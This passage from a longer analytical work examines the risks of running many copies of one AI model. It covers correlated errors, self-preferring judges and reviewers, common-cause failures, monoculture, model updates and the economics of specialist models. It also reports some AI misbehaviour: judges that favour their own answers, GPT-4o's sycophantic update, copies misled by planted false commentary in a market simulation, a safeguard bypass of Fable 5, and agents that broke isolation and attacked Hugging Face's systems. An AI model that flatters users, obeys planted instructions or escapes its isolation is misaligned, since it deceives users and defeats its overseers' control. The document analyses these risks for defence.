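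Ganesh and colleagues repeated every test ten times with different random draws. The scores and the details of the code varied, but the same problems recurred. Teams that mixed different models had them too, which fits the finding that models from different developers share many errors. A manager can at least record each copy's score before the discussion starts. If those scores were far apart and the discussion added no new facts, the later agreement is weak evidence.

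### A reviewer with the same blind spots

A reviewer that hasn't taken part in a discussion avoids the pull towards agreement, but it may still overlook the faults that its own model tends to produce. Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs, 5% of them contain a flaw, and a reviewer misses 20% of flaws on average. These figures suggest that 100 flawed programs will get through. But if the reviewer is another copy of the writer's model and misses 70% of the kind of flaw that model makes, 350 will get through.

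Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the share that gets through as

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where b is the probability that the writer makes a flaw on a given task, t is the probability that the reviewer would miss it, and E stands for the average over all tasks. The covariance is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same tasks. In the example it is 2.5 percentage points, the difference between 3.5% and 1%. Even two unrelated people have some covariance, because some tasks are hard for everybody. Sharing weights probably adds to it, since a pattern that a model often writes is one that it also tends to regard as normal.

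An operator can estimate the size of the problem by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. The ratio here is 70/20, or 3.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer misses both kinds of flaw equally often. Ghanem proposes this test but reports no results from it.

Adding reviewers with the same weights may not help much, because if no copy recognises the remaining 70% of flaws, a second copy will miss them too. One copy's review still removes 30% of the flaws in this example, so it is worthwhile if it costs little and doesn't make good programs worse.

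### Judges that favour similar models

Companies also use models as judges, to grade answers that no automatic test can check. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether judges give higher grades to models that make the same mistakes as they do. To answer this, they needed a measure of similarity that high accuracy doesn't inflate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, even if their errors are unrelated. They therefore match on 82% of questions by chance, while two models that are right 60% of the time match on only 52%. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

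k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each 90% accurate and match on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5, where 0.82 is the match rate expected if their errors were unrelated. This is halfway between unrelated errors (k = 0) and identical ones (k = 1).

Goel and colleagues keep this form in their own measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), but they count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and use the probability that each model gives to every option. The observed agreement on a question is then the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over its options o, averaged over all questions. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. With m options per question, the expected agreement is

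a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a CAPA of 1 means complete agreement.

Nine open-weight models then judged answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself by this measure. Accuracy explained part of the effect, because good models resemble good judges. But after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy, each judge's scores still correlated with similarity, at between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form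 (51% against 41%).

Shared errors are enough to make a judge overrate similar models. If the judge has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will mark "Sydney" as correct whichever model wrote it, so it overrates any model with the same error. Replacing the judge with a different model helps only if the new one makes different errors. Goel and colleagues note that they found a correlation and didn't show that similarity causes the higher scores.

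Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models used as judges recognise and favour their own writing. A judge might also prefer its own answers because they are better, so several later studies, described in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), tried to separate bias from quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded their own answers too generously, while Llama 3 8B graded its own too harshly.

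In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. The bias appeared even when the judges weren't told which model wrote each answer, and telling them didn't increase it, so they were probably responding to the answers themselves. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even when judges graded against specific criteria. It was stronger for answers that the judge identified as its own, especially in programming.

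### When a copy can catch its twin's mistakes

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Completing a Sudoku requires searching through many possibilities, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits. A copy that often fails to solve such a puzzle may still recognize when another copy's solution is wrong.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of tasks. They measured how much a checker could improve accuracy if a model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. If the model is right 60% of the time, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and half of wrong ones raises accuracy to 73%. If the checker accepts 80% of wrong answers instead of half, accuracy rises only to 63%.

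Checking helped most in mathematics and logic. Models gained little from checking their own answers on any kind of task, and they gained most when a model from a different family did the checking. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain less from checking their own answers because they already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

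A fresh context may help the reviewer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models correct a mistake in their own output with how often they correct the same mistake in text from outside. The gap, where 0% means that a model does equally well at both, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the mistake made models more likely to correct it, so they were able to catch some of the errors they had been missing. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) used findings like these to argue that a reviewer should start in a new session, where the work looks like somebody else's.

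The measured benefit of a new session is small so far. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) re-analyzes data from that earlier work. A fresh copy of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.6% for finding errors without raising false alarms, compared with 27.1% for a copy that reviewed its work in the original session. The difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing a second time in the original session lowered the score to 21.7%.

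Giving the reviewer a different instruction from the writer's can direct it to faults the writer wasn't checking for. The coding teams that halved their security flaws were copies of one model, with one writing and the others reviewing for a particular quality. An external test helps more, because its result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. In the translation of Bun, the compiler and the test suite could still catch an error every reviewing copy had missed.

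### Same-model and cross-model code review

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in every pairing of writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code, and had to submit either the original program or a corrected version as the final answer.

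| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 clearly benefited from review by a copy of itself, which repaired 21 failed programs and broke six working ones, a net gain of 15. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke five working ones, a net gain of 21, so the copy achieved about 70% of Claude's improvement. Not every repair needed much insight. In one case, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading the program.

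When Claude reviewed its own programs, it repaired three and broke three, for no net gain. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13, in one case by replacing a working method with a faulty one. A different model is therefore not automatically a better reviewer, and a weaker one can do harm if it is allowed to rewrite the work. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether a change is needed before it writes one. Claude alone scored higher than any reviewed GPT-5.5 draft and cost $0.23 per problem, about half as much as having Claude review GPT-5.5.

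Song measured how much two reviews overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted 150 errors in them. One review by a fresh copy of Claude found 56 errors. Adding a second review by another fresh copy brought the total to 64, while adding a review by GPT-5.4 instead brought it to 85. Some of the difference may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with both results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and one review from each model found 82, a difference that could be chance.

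The type of work also mattered. The fresh copy of Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%), because it raised fewer false alarms, but much lower on tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). These figures are rough, because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and the three rounds of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Song also couldn't check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output.

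## Faults and attacks that affect every copy at once

Shared weaknesses also affect when failures happen. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model as customer-service agents, and each copy has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about 100 fail each day, give or take 10. Now suppose every failure has the same trigger, such as an unusual date format the model can't process, and the trigger appears on 1% of days. The average is still 100 failures a day, but on most days no copies fail, and on one day in a hundred all 10,000 do.

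Engineers call this common-cause failure. Most real systems fall somewhere between the two extremes. If the failures of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the number of failures among N copies has a standard deviation of

√(N p (1 − p) (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

where p is each copy's chance of failing. For the 10,000 customer-service agents, this gives:

| Correlation between copies' failures | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
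|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

A correlation of only 0.01 between the copies' failures makes the number that fail each day ten times as variable. If the company employs enough people to take over from 200 failed copies, independent failures will almost never exceed that capacity, since even 150 in one day would be a one-in-a-million event. But if a common fault makes all 10,000 copies fail at once, the company has nobody to take over from the other 9,800.

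Backup copies also help less when some failures have a common cause. Suppose that a tenth of each copy's 1% daily risk of failure comes from a common trigger and the rest is independent. Two copies assigned to the same task then both fail on about 0.11% of days, compared with 0.01% if all failures were independent. Adding more backups can't bring the figure below 0.1%, because the common trigger stops every copy.

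When a job is split into parts that must all work, it is more likely to succeed if the copies fail together than if they fail independently. Suppose 100 copies each write one module of a program, and each has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake. The whole program works only 37% of the time if the mistakes are independent, but 99% of the time if a single trigger causes them all.

### Inputs that mislead every copy

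A document that leads one copy to a wrong conclusion 90% of the time will do the same to other copies that read it in the same context. An attacker can therefore practise on one copy and expect similar results from the rest. By contrast, a fraudster who deceives one bank clerk learns much less about how to deceive the next. Random sampling gives little protection, because the coverage formula also applies to repeated attacks. A trick that succeeds 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

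Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this problem monoculture collapse. A monoculture is reliance on one model, or on closely similar ones, for many tasks. In their hypothetical example, a bank uses five agents to detect fraud, each with its own job, but all are fine-tuned versions of one base model. Criminals find a way of wording transactions that the base model misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. This can happen without any communication between the agents, so isolating them doesn't prevent it.

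### False news in a simulated market

Financial markets are a good place to study this effect, because many traders react to the same news. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, built a simulated market with language models as traders. They divide each trader's order into two parts:

order = λ × (true value − price) + r

The first part pushes the price towards the true value, and λ measures how strongly. The remainder, r, covers everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or a worrying headline. If r has variance σ² for each trader and an average correlation of ρ between traders, then its average over N traders has variance

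(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This is the same split as the A + B/N for averaging copies' estimates, and adding traders cannot reduce the ρσ² term.

The floor has two sources. Let M be the variance that traders share because they run the same model, S the variance that all traders share because they are in the same situation, and E the variance that belongs to each trader alone. For copies of one model,

ρ = (M + S) / (M + S + E)

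With M = 3, S = 2 and E = 5, the correlation is 0.5 and the floor is 5. If the market instead had many different models in equal numbers that shared only their situation, the floor would fall to 2, because mixing models can remove M but not S.

Ross and colleagues measured the correlation by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, averaging five answers from each model, and comparing what remained after removing the corrective part. The floor was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. By the earlier formula for the effective number of copies, such models, however many, would be equivalent to at most about two independent ones. These were different models, so the result doesn't measure the correlation between copies of one model, which would also share M.

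Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, but pairs from the same developer were not significantly more alike than other pairs. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from several companies doesn't address the main cause of the correlation. The evidence for this is thin because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are far from independent.

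The market had one asset and ran for 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 about two thirds of the way through. The AI traders in each run were copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small version of Gemini 2.0). Other traders, called "noise traders", bought and sold at random. As copies replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely, because the copies agreed with each other and the signal they shared was accurate. When all the traders were copies, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet.

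The researchers then added eight pieces of commentary to every copy's context in every round. All eight claimed that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and told the copies to trade on a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120 and the price was still near 100, a copy that accepted the claim would value the asset at 92 to 96 and sell when it should have bought. In markets made up entirely of copies, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in markets with only noise traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction was 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini, compared with 100% for all three when the commentary was harmless.

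This is good evidence that copies can switch from stabilising a market to destabilising it when they all receive the same false information. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Each market contained only one model, and three models are too few to tell whether Sonnet did worse because it was more capable. The commentary also contained an instruction, so some of the damage may have come from copies following it. Ross and colleagues varied the copies' share of the market but not the number of traders, so they didn't directly test the formula's prediction about group size. According to the formula, the simplest remedy is to give copies different sources of information, which would reduce S.

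Trading programs caused similar trouble before language models existed. Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when programs with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

### Harmful text that spreads between agents

In the simulation, the false commentary reached every copy from outside, but a misled agent can also mislead others that read its messages. Suppose each affected agent sends the message to five others, and each reader has a 30% chance of being affected. Each affected agent then affects 1.5 others on average, and the message can spread through the whole group. If half of the agents run a model that is not affected by the message, the average falls to 0.75, and the spread dies out after reaching about four agents on average, counting the first (1/(1 − 0.75) = 4).

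Copies of one model are all about equally susceptible to an attack that spreads through messages between agents, so a group of them has no resistant members to slow it unless their instructions differ. A mixture of models helps only if some of them are resistant. An operator can also slow the spread by reducing the number of agents that read each message, whatever models they run.

The hiring experiment by Ganesh and colleagues, in which one biased copy lastingly influenced the other three, is a mild example of such spread.

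A far more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Shared weights alone therefore can't explain why so many acted together, or why about 500 didn't join. What each agent had read by then may partly explain which ones joined.

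### A faulty update

An update replaces the weights in every copy. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* puts the number of active users at 500 million.

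OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users tend to like agreement. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Identical copies should make a fault like this easy to find before release. If a fault appears in 1% of conversations, 300 test conversations have a 95% chance of showing it at least once, however many copies the company plans to run. But testers have to recognise the fault, and the tests OpenAI required before a launch didn't include one for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and it scored well on other tests. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later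 called the wrong decision.

The problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, which reduced the harm at once. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week because the company could correct every copy as quickly as it had changed them.

Faults that affect only some copies can last longer than faults that affect every copy. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, none of them in the weights. In one, which began on 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts and got worse answers. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how traffic was distributed made it much more common from 29 August, and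 in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Some users were affected much more than others, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

A second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In the third, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Both faults involved Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of hardware Anthropic runs its models on. Neither affected customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google.

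Different hardware therefore limited the damage, but it also delayed the diagnosis, because some users complained while others saw nothing wrong, and the symptoms varied between platforms. Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August and released its fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September, a month after the fault began. OpenAI recognised its faulty update within three days. The cases differ in other ways too, but when every copy has the same fault, all users can report the same problem.

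### When a model becomes unavailable

If a provider's servers go down, all the copies on them stop, whatever their weights. A provider can also withdraw a model while its servers are working, as happened to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release on 9 June 2026.

On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and global access to Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after the cutoff (see also Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online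 after a two-week government standoff*).

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The government had learned of the report. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Its original statement says that the government's order gave no details of the security concern.

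However serious the bypass was, one report about one technique led to the suspension of every copy. A firm that had assigned a thousand copies of Fable 5 to a project lost them all in one evening, which almost never happens with a thousand employees. The suspension lasted longer than the whole translation of Bun had taken.

Mythos 5 would have been no use as a backup. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and the order covered both. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a firm that had already tested its work on Claude Opus 4.8 could switch to it. A model from another company would also have protected the firm against a problem with Anthropic as a whole.

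The repair applied to every user, as the fault had. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small model that checks requests and answers, and reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, which affects every user too.

### One model to attack or many

In 2003, the security expert Daniel Geer and six colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* that reliance on Microsoft's software had made the world's computers dangerously uniform. Nearly all of them had the same flaws, so one malicious program could spread across them all. The group borrowed the idea of monoculture from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can destroy a whole harvest if every field contains the same crop.

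However, each additional model brings its own weaknesses. Suppose any model has a 5% chance in a given month of containing a weakness that attackers can find and use. A company with 10,000 copies of one model then has a 5% chance of losing all of them. If it runs ten models with 1,000 copies each, and their weaknesses are independent, it has a 40% chance that at least one model is attacked successfully, in which case it will usually lose only 1,000 copies. The average loss is 500 copies a month in both cases.

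Whether one model or ten is safer depends on what an attacker needs. If a single compromised copy can reach the customer database, the company is better off with one model, because ten models give the attacker ten chances to get in. If the company can survive losing 1,000 copies but not 10,000, it is better off splitting its copies across ten models. Using one model also lets the security team spend all its time on that model. Reid and colleagues list easier maintenance and more predictable behaviour among the benefits of a single model, and note that making agents different takes resources.

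Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that running the same software everywhere can be a sensible defence if each machine automatically varies the details that attacks depend on. Language models have no proven equivalent of this variation. Giving a copy different instructions can change which inputs mislead it, but does not remove the weaknesses in its weights.

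### Should everyone use the same model for decisions?

A related debate concerns decisions about people, such as whom to hire. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make firms collectively worse off even when it is more accurate than their own methods and each firm sensibly chooses it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the model behind this result, in which two firms each hire one person, in random order, and the second chooses from whoever is left.

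In a small example with the same structure, Ann, Ben and Cat are worth 3, 2 and 1 points to whichever firm hires them. Each firm has its own algorithm, which ranks them correctly 60% of the time, swaps Ann and Ben 20% of the time, and swaps Ben and Cat the other 20%. The algorithm they could share instead makes each mistake only 18% of the time.

| Algorithms | First hire, average | Second hire, average | Both together |
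|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own | 2.80 | 2.04 | 4.84 |
| Both firms use the shared one | 2.82 | 2.00 | 4.82 |

The first firm benefits from the better algorithm, but the second loses more than the first gains, because it relies on the same ranking, which may contain a mistake, instead of an independent judgement from its own algorithm. When the shared algorithm puts Cat above Ben, one of the firms is certain to hire Cat. Yet if either firm alone went back to its own algorithm, its average hire would fall from 2.410 points to 2.408.

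The loss in this example is tiny, and Hedden and Raghavan argue that such losses are generally modest when firms can choose freely. They cite a proof that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by choosing for themselves. A firm gains an advantage by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks, so it has a reason to look for other information.

They also reject the most common objection to monoculture, that anyone the algorithm ranks badly will be turned down everywhere. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A shared algorithm changes who misses out. It could put every member of some group at the bottom, but separate algorithms can also leave a whole group without jobs, even if none of them ranks the group last. Discrimination may be easier to detect and correct with a single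 algorithm, since its ranking directly determines who gets hired.

Another worry is that a single algorithm gives applicants one target to manipulate. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this can happen, but note that even when firms use separate algorithms, an applicant may do best by learning to beat one of them. Averaging several algorithms into one would make such tricks less effective, because a trick that works on one of the algorithms may not work on the others.

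The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive concerns learning. If people repeatedly choose between two treatments and always take the one with the better results so far, an early run of bad luck may lead everyone who sees those results to abandon the better treatment. Nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Several groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make this mistake. In simulations of 1,000 choices, dividing people into more groups made it more likely that the combined results identified the better option. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that separate groups do better than one over a long enough period. Copies that save their findings to a common file face the same risk, though an operator can reduce it by telling a few of them to keep testing the less promising option.

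Hedden and Raghavan mainly propose addressing both information problems by combining many algorithms into one. In their simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms that all used the average of many independent estimates hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own estimate, and clearly better people than firms that all relied on one ordinary estimate. Copies of a single model resemble the firms relying on one estimate, because they share one set of weights. Averaging requires several good algorithms whose errors differ, so the high correlations between current language models would reduce the gain.

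This defence of monoculture is about the quality of decisions and hardly addresses simultaneous breakdowns. If every firm used the same average of ten algorithms, a bad update to the system that combines them would still affect every firm on the same day.

The argument about exclusion also depends on a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to loans and university admissions, but leave medicine and criminal justice for later work. Hospitals don't have a limit on how many patients can receive a diagnosis. If every hospital relied on the same model and it failed to recognise a rare disease, a patient who sought a second opinion at another hospital would probably get the same wrong answer.

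## Training specialists instead of copying a general model

A specialist is a model whose weights are trained for one narrow kind of work. For example, an insurance company with a million claims a year could have copies of a general model read them, or it could train a smaller model only to read claims. The smaller model might cost a fifth as much per claim and might even make fewer mistakes, but it would be no use for writing the company's software.

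### Four ways to specialise

The cheapest way to specialise a copy is to leave its weights unchanged and give it instructions, tools and stored notes for one kind of work. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, does this with up to 16 workers, swapping each worker's instructions and tools between assignments. A worker may browse the web for one assignment and review another worker's findings in the next. The change takes effect at once and disappears when the operator deletes the text. But the copy can only use abilities already in its weights, and long instructions take up space in every context.

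An adapter adds a small number of new weights to the old ones. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables. If W is a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA uses

W + B × A

in its place, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only A and B, which together have 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. The operator can remove the adapter at any time and get the original model back exactly. One server can also hold the base model once along with dozens of adapters, so a claims specialist and a contracts specialist can share most of their memory.

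Full fine-tuning changes every weight. This leaves more room for improvement, but it takes far more memory and produces a new model to store and load. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for running the model. A model with 8 billion weights that runs in 16 gigabytes therefore needs at least 128 gigabytes for training. Training on one subject can also weaken a model in others. The operator can undo this damage by reloading the saved original, but that also removes the new skill.

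The most expensive option is to train a separate model from scratch. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, puts the training of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and the cost at about $5.5 million. On 2,000 chips, that training would take 58 days. The cost excludes the research before the final training run. The largest models cost much more, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

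By comparison, the computing for further training can be almost free. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it on another 100 million tokens about insurance claims would take 1/148,000 as much computing, or about $37 at the same price and efficiency. Reinforcement learning costs more, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from.

The table gives rough orders of magnitude, leaving out the cost of data and testing.

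| Form | Computing cost | Time to make | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tools, notes | Almost nothing | Minutes to days | Delete the text |
| Adapter | Tens to thousands of dollars | Hours to days | Unload the adapter |
| Full further training | Hundreds of dollars to millions | Days to weeks | Reload the original weights |
| From scratch | Millions of dollars or more | Months | Go back to another model |

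### How many tasks pay for a specialist

Suppose a specialist costs F dollars to make, and each task costs g dollars with the general model and s dollars with the specialist. After n tasks, the company has spent ng on the general model or F + ns on the specialist. The two are equal when

n = F / (g − s)

If a specialist costs $200,000 upfront (F) and $0.10 per task (s), and the general model costs $0.50 per task (g), the specialist saves $0.40 per task and recovers its upfront cost after 500,000 tasks. The insurance company would reach that number in six months, while a firm with 50,000 claims a year would need ten years.

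Since the computing can cost so little, most of the $200,000 will usually pay for people's work. They have to collect old claims, remove customers' private details and check that the recorded decisions were right. They also have to build a test of whether the specialist is good enough, and run it again after every change. If policies change and the company spends $100,000 a year on retraining and testing, its net saving falls from $400,000 a year to $300,000, and it breaks even after eight months.

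A small difference in accuracy can matter more than the price of computing. If the specialist makes one more mistake per hundred claims than the general model, and each mistake costs $20 to fix, the saving per claim falls from $0.40 to $0.20 and the break-even point doubles to a million claims. If it makes one fewer, the saving rises to $0.60 and the break-even point falls to 333,000.

Idle hardware also reduces the saving. Suppose a company has three kinds of work. On any day one kind needs 200 copies and the others need 50 each, but the busy kind changes from day to day. Three hundred copies of a general model can do all the work. With a specialist for each kind, the company needs room for 200 copies of each, or 600 in total, and half of them are idle on any given day. Adapters largely avoid this, because the same base model can serve whichever kind of work is busy. It is also harder to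 fill the large batches that make copies cheap to run when a specialist has few users.

### When the general model gets cheaper first

The break-even formula assumes that the general model's price stays fixed, but in practice it falls very fast. In *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), as summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that reached a given score at each date on five tests of mathematics, science and skill at games. Pplware's Portuguese account of the report, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of them correctly at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna got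 the same score for $0.0004 a question.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a separate collection of prices and test results and found a somewhat slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

At 47% a quarter, the general model's $0.50 per claim would drop to the specialist's $0.10 in 7.6 months. After that the specialist saves nothing. If claims arrive at a steady rate, the average saving per claim until then is

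(g − s)/ln(g/s) − s

which comes to about $0.15 instead of $0.40. The company would have to process 1.35 million claims within those 7.6 months to recover its $200,000. A slower decline at a constant rate extends the deadline but leaves the number of claims the same. With the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, the deadline would be between 8 and 12 months.

Preparation time makes this worse. If the company takes three months to train and test the specialist, the general model will cost only $0.265 per claim by the time the specialist handles its first one. The company would need 2.9 million claims in the remaining four and a half months to break even. With a million claims a year, it shouldn't train this specialist, even though the simple formula gave a payback time of six months.

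The calculation assumes that the specialist's cost stays at $0.10. Cheaper chips would lower it. So would moving to a newer, more efficient base model, though the company would then have to pay for training again. Prices also fall more slowly over time. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of a given level of performance drops by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches that level, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. For a task that general models have been able to do for two years, the slower rate applies, which gives the company about a year.

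Emberson and Roodman warn that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, so prices for real work may fall more slowly. Customers also don't switch to the cheapest model every month, but the cheapest general model a company could switch to is still the right comparison when it is deciding whether to train a specialist. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that customers who expect a better and cheaper AI service within months have little reason to commit to one now. The same applies to a company considering committing to its own model.

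### A specialist that its successor overtook

General models get better as well as cheaper, and OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a case of this happening within months. In 2024 OpenAI prepared a version of its reasoning model o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It gave the model extra reinforcement learning on programming problems and built a system to choose among the model's attempts. The system wrote thousands of candidate programs, ran them on test inputs the model generated, grouped the programs that behaved alike and ranked the groups.

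Extra training raised o1's rating on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 1673 to 1807, and choosing among its attempts raised it further to 2214. But o3, a later general model, reached 2724 without any of the special selection methods.

At the contest, the specialist, o1-ioi, scored 213 points out of 600 with the 50 submissions allowed per problem, while a gold medal required about 360. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, and it scored 396. For each problem, the researchers collected about 1,000 attempts and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. OpenAI's engineers had designed o1-ioi's checks by hand, but o3 had learned to do a similar check in training. It would write a slow, simple program whose answers were easy to trust, then compare them with the answers from its fast program.

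o3's win over o1-ioi is good evidence that a company can spend months on a specialist and then lose to the next general model, but it doesn't show that specialising is useless. OpenAI trained o3 with far more reinforcement learning than o1 and tested it after the contest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being general from the effects of being newer and having more training. OpenAI also didn't test whether special preparation would have improved o3. Most of o1-ioi's gain on Codeforces came from choosing among its attempts, which added 407 rating points, while the change to its weights added 134.

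Methods of that kind were soon used again. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia reached a gold-medal score on the IOI 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI with published weights. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked them. The next year, some of them changed the weights as well.

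### A small specialist against larger models

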